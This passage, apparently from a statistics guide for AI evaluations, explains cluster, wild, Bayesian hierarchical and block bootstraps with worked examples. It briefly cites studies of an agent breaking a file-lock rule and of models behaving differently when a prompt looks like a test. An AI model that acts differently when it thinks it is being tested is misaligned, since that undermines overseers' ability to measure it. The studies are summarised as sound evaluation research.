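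D'Oro and colleagues tested this in 200 simulated evaluations with eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. Redrawing runs alone gave 17% coverage, redrawing configurations as well gave 56%, and adding scenarios gave 95%. They conclude that every level is necessary, but they never tested redrawing scenarios alone. The standard deviation was 0.25 between scenarios and 0.05 between configurations, so differences between scenarios made up more than 95% of the variance of a scenario's average score. Redrawing only whole scenarios, with all their runs, should have given about 93% coverage.

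Another of their simulations shows that the extra stages can widen the interval unnecessarily. With ten scenarios of similar difficulty per app, the full hierarchical bootstrap had 100% coverage and an average width of 0.061. Removing the configuration stage reduced the width to 0.024, and coverage stayed at 100%. Both intervals were wider than necessary, because a 95% interval only needs to contain the true value 95% of the time.

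### Crossed prompts and seeds

When the same random seeds run under every prompt, the trials form a table with no independent clusters, and drawing whole rows is no longer enough. Take $N$ prompts and $V$ seeds with one trial for each combination. Let $\sigma_p^2$, $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ be the variances due to the prompt, the seed and everything specific to one combination. The score's variance splits as it did for prompts and templates:

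$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{NV}.$$

If the bootstrap draws prompts with all their trials, every resample contains the same seeds in the same proportions. A seed that made the tasks easier raises all the resampled scores equally, so the interval does not reflect uncertainty from the choice of seeds. Similarly, drawing seeds with all their trials leaves out uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

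Drawing prompts and seeds independently captures both, but overstates the remainder. A combination enters the resample as many times as its prompt came up, multiplied by the number of times its seed came up. This product varies more than either count, and as a result the bootstrap counts $\sigma_r^2/NV$ about three times. For a test with 400 prompts and ten seeds, suppose that $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$ are both 0.08 and that seeds shift the pass rate with a standard deviation of 4 points. Leaving aside the bias from having only ten seeds, the standard errors are:

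| Resampling unit | Standard error (points) | Coverage of the normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1.48 | 86% |
| Seeds | 1.34 | 82% |
| Prompts and seeds | 2.05 | 96% |
| (True value) | 1.95 | 95% |

The overcount is harmless here because the remainder is small. It would matter if neither prompts nor seeds had much effect of their own.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shows how much the choice of what to resample can matter. In the study, 53 students each ran language models on an overlapping selection of 394 test questions, sampling 50 answers per question. Students wrote their own prompts, so both the student and the question could affect the results. For the smallest model on a maths competition test, the correlation between how consistently it answered and whether its majority answer was right was 0.47. The 95% interval ran from 0.25 to 0.64 when Ding resampled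 students and then questions within students, and from 0.38 to 0.54 when Ding resampled questions alone. Ding reports both because resampling students does not account for questions that many of them shared, and neither interval fully covers both sources of variation.

Seeds are easier to handle when each seed defines its own task. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied whether written reasoning keeps an agent from breaking a rule. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones, while a background job kept toggling the locks. Each seed set the starting state of the file system, and every condition used the same 500 seeds for the model Qwen3-8B, so each seed had one episode with reasoning and a matching one without.

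Mouseli and Moayedi bootstrap by resampling seeds, and for each seed drawn they include its episode from every condition. They then recompute each condition's violation rate as total violations divided by total attempts to move or delete a file. Without reasoning, the agent broke the rule in 130 of 570 attempts (22.8%, interval 19.5% to 26.2%). When the agent reasoned but the experimenters deleted its reasoning after each turn, it broke the rule in 14 of 737 attempts (1.9%).

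Clustering made almost no difference to the width of these intervals, because most of the dependence disappears when an episode contains only about one attempt. Treating the 570 attempts as independent gives 19.4% to 26.3%. Drawing shared seeds helps mainly when comparing conditions. Mouseli and Moayedi also compared the effect of keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt with the effect of reasoning at all. They computed the ratio of the two effects in every resample and took the 95th percentile, 7.6%, as an upper bound. All these intervals apply to new random starting states for one task with one set of instructions, and more seeds would not extend them to other tasks.

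The same rule applies when two models share prompts, so each draw has to select the prompts for both. With separate draws, one resample might contain many hard prompts for model A and few for model B. The interval for the difference between their scores would then be as wide as if the models had taken different tests. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models recognise social-engineering attacks, draws from 20 families of scenarios and uses the same draws for all models and all paired comparisons. For a difference between averages, applying Miller's clustered formula to the score differences gives nearly the same result.

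Pairing can make small differences detectable. Indeed's engineers asked five small models 1,351 maths questions, five times with instructions to reason step by step and five times without. For Qwen 3 8B, the reasoning instruction lowered accuracy by 1.0 point, with a paired interval from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Extra answers did not always narrow the interval much; for Gemma 3 12B, the difference was so consistent within questions that five answers per question narrowed it by only 3% compared with one.

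### Few clusters

The cluster bootstrap needs many clusters, however many trials they contain. With few clusters, its interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, it measures the spread of the cluster averages around their own mean, which is always closer to them than the true value is. This multiplies the expected variance by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of clusters. Second, the estimated variance is noisy, and when it happens to be small, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean is too short.

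The t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, allows for the noise. The table gives the t multiplier for $G$ clusters of equal size with normally distributed averages, and the coverage of an interval that uses 1.96 and the bootstrap's variance instead.

| Clusters | t multiplier | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 93% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 94% |

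Real cluster averages are often skewed, which can lower coverage further. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, resampling whole templates gave 85% coverage instead of 90%. Indeed's engineers note that Field and Welsh (2007), who used far fewer clusters than Indeed did, found that the cluster bootstrap consistently underestimated the variance.

The simplest remedy is to multiply the clustered variance by $G/(G-1)$ and use the t multiplier with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. Under the table's assumptions, this restores 95% coverage exactly. For the 20 prompts with a score of 80%, it widens the normal interval from 62–98% to 61–99%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated texts grouped by author and similarly found that formula-based intervals were accurate only after adjusting both the effective sample size and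 the degrees of freedom.

Anglin also found the hierarchical bootstrap more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each author wrote a moderate number of texts, though its intervals were too wide when each wrote only a few. This need not contradict the argument about double counting, because with small samples the excess variance from the second stage may make up for the variance the cluster bootstrap misses. It is risky to rely on the two errors offsetting each other, since the cluster bootstrap's shortfall depends on the number of clusters, while the second stage's excess depends on the within-cluster variance.

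With three clusters, the bootstrap hardly works. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest-scoring cluster three times. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the 95% interval runs from the lowest cluster average to the highest. If cluster averages are equally likely to fall above or below the true value, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time, so the interval misses the true value and coverage is 75%. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn to copy names, had this problem because its prompts came from only three or four sentence templates. It reports intervals from resampling templates and then items within them, as well as intervals from resampling items alone, and warns against relying on either alone. Resampling only items gives more clusters, but the interval then doesn't apply to new templates.

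Econometricians often use the wild cluster bootstrap when clusters are few. Instead of redrawing clusters, it keeps all of them and randomly flips the signs of their errors:

1. Choose a possible true value $\mu_0$ and subtract it from every score.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its differences.
3. Recompute the average difference divided by its clustered standard error.
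4. Repeat many times. Reject $\mu_0$ if the observed value of this ratio is more extreme than 95% of the recomputed ones.
5. The interval contains every $\mu_0$ that the test does not reject.

Because this test compares studentized statistics, noise in the standard error affects the observed and recomputed values alike. Every resample also includes every cluster. But $G$ clusters have only $2^G$ patterns of signs, and reversing all the signs leaves the size of the ratio unchanged. With five clusters, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/16$, or 6.25%, so the test can never reject at the 5% level and the 95% interval is unbounded. With coin-toss signs, a bounded 95% interval requires at least six clusters.

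The method also assumes that a cluster's error is about as likely to be $+x$ as $-x$. That assumption is often reasonable for the difference between two models, but not for a pass rate near 0% or 100%. If most prompts never produce a harmful output and a few produce many, the errors are strongly skewed. For a plain average over equal clusters, the wild cluster bootstrap amounts to a sign-flip test like the one Mouseli and Moayedi use for some paired comparisons. They report that, with few violations, a percentile interval can exclude zero even when the sign-flip test finds no significant difference.

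*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which examines whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, reports a similar disagreement. The analysis draws 20 items with replacement, each with 84 responses, and refits a regression every time. For one effect on refusals, the 95% percentile interval ran from 0.04 to 1.03, which excludes zero, but a test based on the studentized statistic gave a p-value of 0.062. For harmful compliance, 26 of the 1,000 refits failed because the resample had too little variation in the outcome. The paper excludes them and relies on a large-sample formula for that result. Excluding them selectively removes resamples with little variation, and the formula is not obviously safer with only 20 items and few harmful responses.

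### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model replaces resampling with the assumption that each cluster's pass probability is drawn from a common distribution whose average and spread are unknown. The analyst gives both unknowns a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values chosen before seeing the results. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior to a posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of the posterior for the average is the interval. This helps when there are few clusters because the calculation includes the possibility that the true spread is larger than the observed one.

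Bowyer and colleagues tested this approach by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 clustered questions. They drew the overall pass rate $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then drew each cluster's pass probability from a beta distribution with mean $\theta$. A random concentration parameter $d$ set how close these probabilities were to $\theta$. The intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$, which averages about 0.6 over their simulations. For each of 100 values of $\theta$, they generated 200 data sets of each size.

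Their Bayesian interval uses the same model. They draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior, weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of passes in every cluster, and take percentiles of the weighted values of $\theta$. This was the only method with the right coverage at all test sizes. Normal intervals with clustered standard errors had too little coverage on small tests, as did methods that ignored the clusters.

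The experiment is weaker evidence against the cluster bootstrap, because Bowyer and colleagues say only that their bootstrap resampled the original data, not whether it ever drew whole clusters. They also write that they know of no readily available frequentist methods designed for such data, which suggests that they did not have the cluster bootstrap in mind. It would probably have failed on the smallest tests anyway, because they had too few clusters. A fairer comparison would use the clustered standard error with t multipliers. However, in a separate experiment on independent questions, they found that t intervals for the difference between two models had better coverage but were extremely wide on very small tests.

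The Bayesian method also had the advantage that the data came from exactly the model it assumed. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing $\theta$ from narrower distributions or fixing it at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and coverage stayed close to its target. But these checks varied only the overall pass rate. The clusters still followed a beta distribution, and $d$ still came from the method's prior. The checks therefore did not test the assumption about the clusters' spread, which matters most with few clusters.

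*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares naive intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and Bayesian hierarchical models on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. Methods that ignored the grouping in the data could produce spurious differences between models. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The Bayesian estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

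That result concerns estimates more than intervals. A bootstrap leaves the score unchanged, so the shifting estimates are those of the underlying averages. A hierarchical model pulls extreme results towards the overall average, especially when data are scarce, so some extra stability follows from its design. Stable estimates can still be wrong, and stability does not establish that a 95% interval has 95% coverage. The paper recommends HiBayES, a software package for such models that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also promoted for evaluations with nested data.

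Hierarchical models can handle structures that are awkward to resample, such as crossed prompts, seeds and judges, because each factor gets its own term and there is no need to choose a resampling unit. Llewellyn and Gray's *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* uses a model that infers unlabeled clusters by grouping prompts with similar embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). On benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts, the model reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%. A cluster bootstrap could use the same inferred groups, but without accounting for uncertainty in the grouping.

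This flexibility requires more assumptions, which can fail. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* fitted a hierarchical model to repeated runs on a maths competition and an agent benchmark. The model fit markedly better with an added parameter for variability beyond what a fixed pass probability would produce. Agent rankings barely changed, but standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty. A Bayesian interval, like a naive one, can therefore be too narrow if its model leaves out a source of variation.

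Bowyer and colleagues answer the usual objection to priors by using broad ones, so that the benchmark results determine the interval. This works well for the overall pass rate, which all the trials help to estimate. But five clusters provide little information about the spread between them, so even a broad prior for that spread can greatly affect the interval's width. An analyst can check this by refitting the model with several reasonable priors. If the interval changes noticeably, adding clusters would help more than switching methods.

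## Resampling blocks of consecutive trials

Some evaluations produce only one cluster, such as a single conversation of 2,000 turns or a month of tasks by an agent that keeps notes from one task to the next. If each trial depends mainly on the few before it, the evaluator can resample short stretches of consecutive trials instead of whole clusters. Trials within a stretch keep their order and correlation, and the method treats different stretches as independent.

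### The moving-block bootstrap

*The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations* (Künsch, 1989) extended the bootstrap to ordered data in this way. Liu and Singh had independently proposed the same technique in 1988, according to *A General Resampling Scheme for Triangular Arrays of Alpha-Mixing Random-Variables* (Politis and Romano, 1992). For a run of $n$ trials and a block length $\ell$, the technique works as follows.

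1. List every stretch of $\ell$ consecutive trials. These are the blocks. They overlap, and there are $n-\ell+1$ of them.
2. Draw $n/\ell$ blocks at random, with replacement.
3. Join them end to end to make a resampled run of $n$ trials, and compute its score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compute the bootstrap standard error from the resampled scores as before.

For example, twelve pass-or-fail scores might come in streaks: 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. With a block length of 3 there are ten overlapping blocks, which contain 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0 passes. The pass rate of a randomly drawn block has mean 0.5 and variance 0.117. Each resample averages four blocks, so its score has variance $0.117/4 = 0.029$ and the standard error is 0.171. The naive standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/12} = 0.144$. The block standard error is larger because neighbouring trials tend to agree,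 so the pass rate varies more between blocks than it would between groups of three unrelated trials.

Joining blocks also creates pairs of neighbouring trials that never occurred in the run. This doesn't affect a plain average, which ignores order, but it does affect a score computed from neighbouring trials, such as how often an agent succeeds right after a failed step. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) explains how to avoid the problem by first forming the pairs of neighbouring trials and then resampling blocks of pairs, so that every pair in a resample is one that occurred in the run.

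### Long-run variance and the robust standard error

Let $\gamma_k$ be the covariance between two trials $k$ steps apart, so that $\gamma_0$ is the variance of a single trial. The long-run variance adds up the covariances at all distances, before and after:

$$\sigma^2_\infty=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

In a long run of trials, the variance of the average score is close to $\sigma^2_\infty/n$, where $\sigma^2_\infty$ is the long-run variance. Under first-order dependence, $\sigma^2_\infty = \gamma_0(1+r)/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the lag-1 correlation.

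The moving-block bootstrap estimates this quantity without computing any covariance. A block of $\ell$ trials contains $\ell-k$ pairs that are $k$ steps apart, so the variance of a block's average is

$$\frac{1}{\ell^2}\Big(\ell\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}(\ell-k)\gamma_k\Big).$$

A resampled score averages $n/\ell$ independent blocks. Dividing by that number gives, approximately,

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\ell-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{\ell}\Big)\gamma_k\Big].$$

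The bracket is the long-run variance with a weight on each covariance. The weights fall linearly from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance $\ell$, because pairs that are further apart are more likely to end up in different blocks. With a block length of 3, neighbouring trials get a weight of 2/3, trials two steps apart get 1/3, and more distant pairs get 0.

An evaluator can also compute the Newey-West standard error by estimating the covariances from the data, applying the same weights and taking the square root. For the twelve scores, the estimated covariances are 0.25, 0.104 and −0.042 at distances 0, 1 and 2, and the standard error is 0.173. This differs slightly from 0.171 because fewer blocks contain the first and last trials. The normal interval based on the Newey-West standard error is the direct alternative to the block bootstrap interval.

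For a plain average, the two methods therefore correct the interval's width in nearly the same way. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (Lee and Lai, 2008) shows that the block interval improves on the shape of the normal interval only with studentizing or a similar correction.

### Choosing the block length

For the twelve scores, the standard error depends heavily on the block length. It is 0.174 with blocks of two, 0.118 with blocks of four, and exactly zero with blocks of six, because every stretch of six trials contains three passes. A tiny standard error would be right if the streaks were a strict cycle, since highs and lows would cancel within each cycle, but it would be far too small if the streaks arose by chance, and twelve trials are too few to tell which is true.

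The same problem is milder in longer runs. We can calculate the expected bootstrap variance exactly for 200 turns with first-order dependence and a lag-1 correlation of 0.8.

| Block length | Blocks per resample | Average bootstrap variance, as a share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 11% |
| 5 | 40 | 39% |
| 10 | 20 | 57% |
| 25 | 8 | 70% |
| 50 | 4 | 63% |
| 100 | 2 | 30% |

No block length recovers the full variance here, because the run provides only about as much information as 22 independent turns. Short blocks separate too many correlated trials. Long blocks overlap so much that they are nearly identical, so their averages vary too little around their own mean. The estimate from long blocks is also very noisy, because only a few of them are distinct.

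Nordman and Lahiri (2014), in *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap*, describe the trade-off for large samples. The estimated long-run variance is too low by about $B_0/\ell$, and its own sampling variance is about $V_0\ell/n$, where $B_0$ and $V_0$ depend on the covariances. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the sampling variance:

$$\frac{B_0^2}{\ell^2}+\frac{V_0\,\ell}{n},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \ell=\Big(\frac{2B_0^2}{V_0}\Big)^{1/3}n^{1/3}.$$

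The best block length thus grows with the cube root of the number of trials, so it doubles when there are eight times as many trials. Calculating it also requires the constant that multiplies the cube root, which for a first-order series is $\big(6r^2/(1-r^2)^2\big)^{1/3}$. With 200 trials, the best length is then about 5 if $r = 0.3$ and about 18 if $r = 0.8$.

The best block length also depends on what is being estimated. For the distribution function of the studentized error, rather than a variance, it generally grows only with the fourth root of $n$, because the noise then rises with the square of the block length. As $n$ increases from 1,000 to 8,000 trials, the cube root doubles from 10 to 20, while the fourth root rises from 5.6 to 9.5.

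Since $B_0$ and $V_0$ are unknown in practice, Hall, Horowitz and Jing proposed a rule that tries out block lengths on parts of the run. For a variance, its steps are:

1. Choose a plausible pilot block length and estimate the long-run variance from the whole run.
2. Take every stretch of $m$ consecutive trials, with $m$ much smaller than $n$.
3. For each candidate block length, estimate the long-run variance from every stretch, and average the squared differences from the pilot estimate.
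4. Pick the candidate with the smallest average.
5. Multiply it by $(n/m)^{1/3}$ to scale it up to the full run.

The rule still requires a pilot length and a value for $m$, though Bühlmann considers the choice of $m$ less critical than choosing a block length directly. Nordman and Lahiri prove that the relative error of the rule's chosen length shrinks at best as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the error takes 64 times as many trials. A rule by Politis and White, designed specifically for variances, achieves the best possible rate, $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many.

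Bühlmann adds that block length has no practical meaning that an analyst could check against the data. Reporting the standard error for several block lengths is probably the most useful safeguard. If the standard error keeps rising as the blocks get longer, the shorter blocks are separating trials that depend on each other. If it falls again at long lengths, the run may have too few distinct blocks.

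Another option is to split the run into a few large groups, as Ibragimov and Müller proposed. Their method treats the averages of $K$ equal groups of consecutive trials as independent observations and uses a t multiplier with $K-1$ degrees of freedom to allow for the noise. For the 200 turns above, four groups of 50 recover about 91% of the variance on average. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of 1.96, which makes the interval much wider, and coverage is about 94% if the scores are roughly normal.

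Zhang and Shao (2013), in *Fixed-Smoothing Asymptotics for Time Series*, derive the leading error of this method for normally distributed series. The error is small with up to four groups and grows with more, though more groups also tend to make the test more powerful. Under positive dependence, the test rejects the true value too often, so the interval's coverage is too low. A similar refinement for Newey-West intervals replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier to account for noise in the estimated long-run variance.

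### Circular, stationary and tapered blocks

The basic method draws trials from the middle of the run more often than trials near the ends. In the twelve-score example, only one of the ten blocks contains the first trial, while three contain the sixth. The resampled scores therefore centre on a slightly different value from the observed score, and Lee and Lai subtract that value instead of the observed score when they build an interval.

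The circular bootstrap removes the imbalance by joining the end of the run to its beginning. Each of the twelve trials then starts one block and appears in three blocks, so the resampled scores centre exactly on the observed score. The standard error in the example becomes 0.160. However, a few blocks combine the last trials with the first, which were not adjacent in the original run.

The stationary bootstrap varies the block length at random. After each trial, the current block ends with probability $1/\ell$, so blocks have an average length of $\ell$ and the joins between them are not regularly spaced. *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance* (2009) proves that, in large samples, this method's variance estimate is only as noisy as that of a bootstrap with non-overlapping blocks of fixed length. Statisticians had thought that the random lengths made it the noisiest of the block methods.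 The proof also overturned earlier formulas for the method's best block length, so software that chooses the length automatically should use the corrected version of the Politis-White rule.

The tapered bootstrap gives trials near the ends of a block less weight than those in the middle. The basic method's straight-line weights reduce even the covariance between direct neighbours by a fraction $1/\ell$. Tapering flattens the weights at short distances, so it reduces the strongest covariances less. Bühlmann explains that with straight-line weights, the mean squared error of the variance estimate cannot shrink faster than $n^{-2/3}$, even when dependence fades very quickly, and that tapering overcomes this limit. Smoothing the scores before resampling them, covered later, is a related idea.

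These variants change how resampling handles edges, joins and nearby pairs. None of them helps if the data lack the structure that every block method requires.

### What the data must supply

Künsch's theory assumes that the run is stationary, meaning that the average, the spread and the correlation between trials a given distance apart stay the same throughout. It also assumes that trials far apart are nearly independent, a property statisticians call mixing. Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence but still be a small fraction of the run.

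The trials have to be in the order in which the dependence arose. Evaluation software often sorts results by prompt number or shuffles them, so a block may contain trials that ran hours apart. If an evaluator shuffles the 200 turns whose lag-1 correlation is 0.8, the score and its true error stay the same, but short blocks contain mostly unrelated turns, and the bootstrap standard error drops to about a third of the correct value. If the prompts are independent and their order is arbitrary, blocks have no dependence to preserve and only make the standard error estimate noisier.

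A model update in the middle of a run breaks stationarity. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80% to 60% halfway through 1,000 otherwise independent trials. Across repeats with the same update at the same point, the overall pass rate would have a standard error of 1.4 points. The bootstrap draws blocks at random from both halves, so the drop adds to its standard error, which is 1.7 points with blocks of 10, 2.6 with blocks of 50 and 3.4 with blocks of 100. Whatever the block length, the average of 70% describes neither version of the model, so the evaluator should report the two versions separately.

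Żatuchin (2026) points out in *The Dice Roll Method* that such changes can happen without a new version name, since a provider can alter how it batches requests, rounds numbers or routes traffic. Żatuchin checks for this by comparing the distribution of scores in the first and second halves of a run. In an older data set, researchers had given ChatGPT a political questionnaire 100 times under several personas. The two halves differed significantly for 16% of the combinations of question and persona, but for none of the combinations that used politically neutral questions. Żatuchin found no drift in a separate set of answers, but those took only 36 minutes to collect, so the check was weak.

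Block methods can't account for dependence that doesn't fade as trials get further apart. An overly strict judge, for example, lowers every block's score by the same amount, so the differences between blocks don't reflect the judge's strictness. In the earlier 200-turn conversation, where every pair of turns has a correlation of 0.1, short blocks give a bootstrap standard error about a fifth of the correct one, and longer blocks don't help.

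Dependence can also fade too slowly for the standard block bootstrap to work. Under such long-range dependence, the error of an average shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence* notes that the distribution of the sum may not approach a normal curve. Bühlmann reports that a correction factor can repair the block bootstrap when the limit is still normal, but the factor depends on how slowly the error shrinks, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

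Finally, the run has to be many block lengths long. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), a model of how AI innovation and the public response to it influence each other, computes its intervals by resampling three-month blocks from a 12-month test period. This is the same design as the twelve-score example, with ten overlapping blocks and four draws. Ignoring order, there are only 715 possible resamples, and all of them recombine a single year. The random seeds are fixed, so the intervals are exactly reproducible, but they still rest on only four blocks' worth of data.

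Agent evaluations usually consist of many short episodes instead of one long run. Suppose an evaluator lists 300 episodes of 12 steps one after another and draws blocks of 12 steps. Eleven out of twelve blocks would contain the end of one episode and the start of the next. If every pair of steps within an episode has a correlation of 0.4, drawing blocks this way recovers only about 71% of the true variance. Drawing whole episodes recovers practically all of it, and it doesn't require the steps within an episode to be stationary or their dependence to fade.

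*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), which tests measures for judging the individual steps of an agent's run, resamples entire runs because steps within a run are correlated over time. Whole runs are the right blocks whenever there are enough of them. If an evaluation has only two or three very long runs, resampling blocks within each run can show how precisely the evaluation measured those runs, but the interval will not account for variation between runs.

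### Blocks in published evaluations

Published AI evaluations mostly use block resampling to check another interval. *The Price of Thought* (2026), which tests whether extra reasoning improves language models' trading results, uses autocorrelation-robust standard errors for its main analysis. It repeats the comparisons by resampling blocks of 5, 10 and 20 trading sessions. All nine year-long comparisons remained inconclusive at every block length, and another comparison, in which extra reasoning worsened results, remained significant.

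The same study also resampled whole cohorts of trading positions instead of blocks of five sessions. The five-session interval was 1.48 times as wide as the cohort interval for one comparison, but the cohort interval was 1.17 times as wide for another. Both methods led to the same conclusions, but the choice of resampling unit could have changed the conclusion for a result closer to the threshold.

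Żatuchin used blocks of two answers in an audit of brand recommendations, in which three models each answered five gift questions ten times. The standard error of the average number of brands fell from 1.07 with two answers to 0.48 with ten. The first version of the paper compared several curves to describe this decline, but the corrected version of September 2026 drops the comparison. The bootstrap draws its blocks independently, so its standard error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the data look like, and the 55.3% drop from two answers to ten is $1-1/\sqrt5$.

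The curve therefore does not show whether successive answers were dependent. Comparing different block lengths at the same number of answers would have been more informative, though few block lengths are practical with ten answers. Żatuchin partly justifies the blocks by the dependence between tokens within an answer, but this does not make separate answers dependent. Sharing a prompt does not make them dependent either, if the audit concerns only that prompt. The remaining reason to use blocks is drift in the provider's system, but blocks of two would capture very little of it.

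Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, had a clearer reason to expect serial dependence, because their test data were 50 consecutive batches of Wikipedia text and neighbouring batches can come from similar articles. They compared five designs for choosing which few of a language model's many small subnetworks process each token. They bootstrapped the difference in prediction loss between each pair of designs, which removes any difficulty that affects both designs equally. Resampling blocks of 5 and 10 batches widened the intervals by at most 9% compared with resampling single batches.

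This suggests that dependence was weak, but the factor of 1.09 should be compared with a baseline below 1, so it is a somewhat larger increase than it seems. Even if the 50 batches were independent, blocks of 5 would make the intervals about 4% narrower on average, and blocks of 10 about 11% narrower, because there are so few distinct blocks.

Whether single batches or blocks of five are resampled matters for one pair of designs. Ternovtsii and Bilak call two designs equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies within 0.03 of zero. For the two designs that differed most, the interval ran from −0.030 to −0.017 with single batches and from −0.031 to −0.019 with blocks of five. The second interval is slightly narrower but extends past the limit, although the paper still counts the pair as equivalent. The intervals for the other nine pairs are further inside the limit.

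Block intervals can also turn an inconclusive result into a significant one. *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (Guan and Chen, 2026) tested a language model that ranked seven stock-market factors by expected return every month for 36 months. Each month's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, and the scores averaged 0.131.

| Method | 95% interval for the average correlation | Width |
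|---|---|---|
| Single months | −0.023 to 0.282 | 0.305 |
| Blocks of 3 months | 0.013 to 0.268 | 0.255 |
| Blocks of 6 months | 0.039 to 0.228 | 0.189 |

Only the interval that ignores dependence includes zero. Guan and Chen point to a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.14, and negative dependence can make an average more precise. But an autocorrelation estimated from 36 months has a standard error of about 0.17, so −0.14 could easily be due to chance. Even if the autocorrelation were real, the first-order formula would narrow the interval by only 13%, whereas resampling six-month blocks narrowed it by 38%.

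Part of the remaining gap comes from the method. Even if the 36 months were independent, blocks of six would shrink the interval by about 8% on average, because the run contains only six separate blocks. The rest arises because different parts of the run happened to have similar scores. The averages for the three years were 0.111, 0.165 and 0.117. Monthly scores had a standard deviation of about 0.45, and if they were independent, three yearly averages would be this close together in only about 5% of experiments. This could be a sign of negative dependence between months that are further apart, but Guan and Chen offer no mechanism that would make good half-years follow bad ones, and luck is at least as plausible.

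The block intervals also use percentiles that don't account for the noise in a variance estimated from six or twelve blocks. Correcting the six-month interval for its expected shrinkage and using a t multiplier for six blocks would widen it to roughly −0.01 to 0.27, which includes zero again. Guan and Chen keep the wider single-month interval as their main result, along with a sign-flip test (p = 0.11), and describe the evidence as underpowered.

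## What higher-order accuracy means and when it holds

For a plain average, a normal interval with the right standard error already has about the right width, so a bootstrap is worth the extra computation only if it improves the interval's shape. Statisticians measure this improvement by how fast the coverage error shrinks as the number of trials, $n$, grows. A method is first-order accurate if the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and second-order accurate if it is of a smaller order, such as $1/n$. Second-order methods gain this accuracy mostly by correcting for skewness.

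### The normal curve plus a correction

An Edgeworth expansion estimates the error of the normal approximation at a given number of trials, say 100, by adding a series of correction terms to the normal curve. The central limit theorem does not give the size of this error. The first correction term depends on the skewness $\gamma$ of the scores, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Symmetric scores have skewness 0, and scores with an exponential distribution have skewness 2.

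Take $n$ independent scores with true mean $\mu$, and let $T$ be the studentized mean, $(\bar s-\mu)$ divided by the naive standard error. Then

$$P(T\le x)=\Phi(x)+\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{2x^2+1}{6}\,\phi(x)+\text{terms of order }\frac1n,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the height of the normal curve at $x$.

The correction arises because the average keeps some of the scores' skewness and is correlated with its own estimated standard error. If scores have a long right tail, a sample with few extreme values has a low average and a small spread. Write $Z$ for the error of the average divided by its true standard error. For a given $Z$, the estimated variance is off by a fraction of about $\gamma Z/\sqrt n$ on average, so $T\approx Z-\gamma Z^2/(2\sqrt n)$. The skewness of $Z$ contributes $(1-x^2)/6$ to the correction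 and the correlation contributes $x^2/2$, which add up to $(2x^2+1)/6$.

Suppose a developer will deploy an agent only if the average damage it causes per run, in dollars, is below a limit. The developer then needs an upper bound on the mean damage. The normal 95% upper bound is the score plus 1.645 standard errors. It falls below the true mean when $T$ is below $-1.645$, which should happen in 5% of experiments. With skewness 2 and 100 runs, $\gamma/\sqrt n$ is 0.2, $(2x^2+1)/6$ is 1.069 and $\phi(x)$ is 0.103. Their product is 0.022, so the bound misses about 7.2% of the time. For exponential scores, the next term in the series raises this to about 7.8%. A lower bound has the opposite error and misses only about 2.8% of the time by the leading term. So when damage has a long right tail, the normal upper bound is too low more often than it should be, and the developer could deploy an agent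 whose average damage exceeds the limit.

Halving the correction takes four times as many runs. For a 95% two-sided interval, the leading term falls to a tenth of the intended 2.5% on each side only at about 4,600 independent scores. This is close to the sample of roughly 5,000 that Hesterberg found necessary for exponential data.

### How studentizing captures the correction

The studentized bootstrap, also called the bootstrap-t, replaces the normal multiplier with one estimated from the data.

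1. Compute the score $\bar s$ and its standard error.
2. Draw a resample and compute its average and its own standard error.
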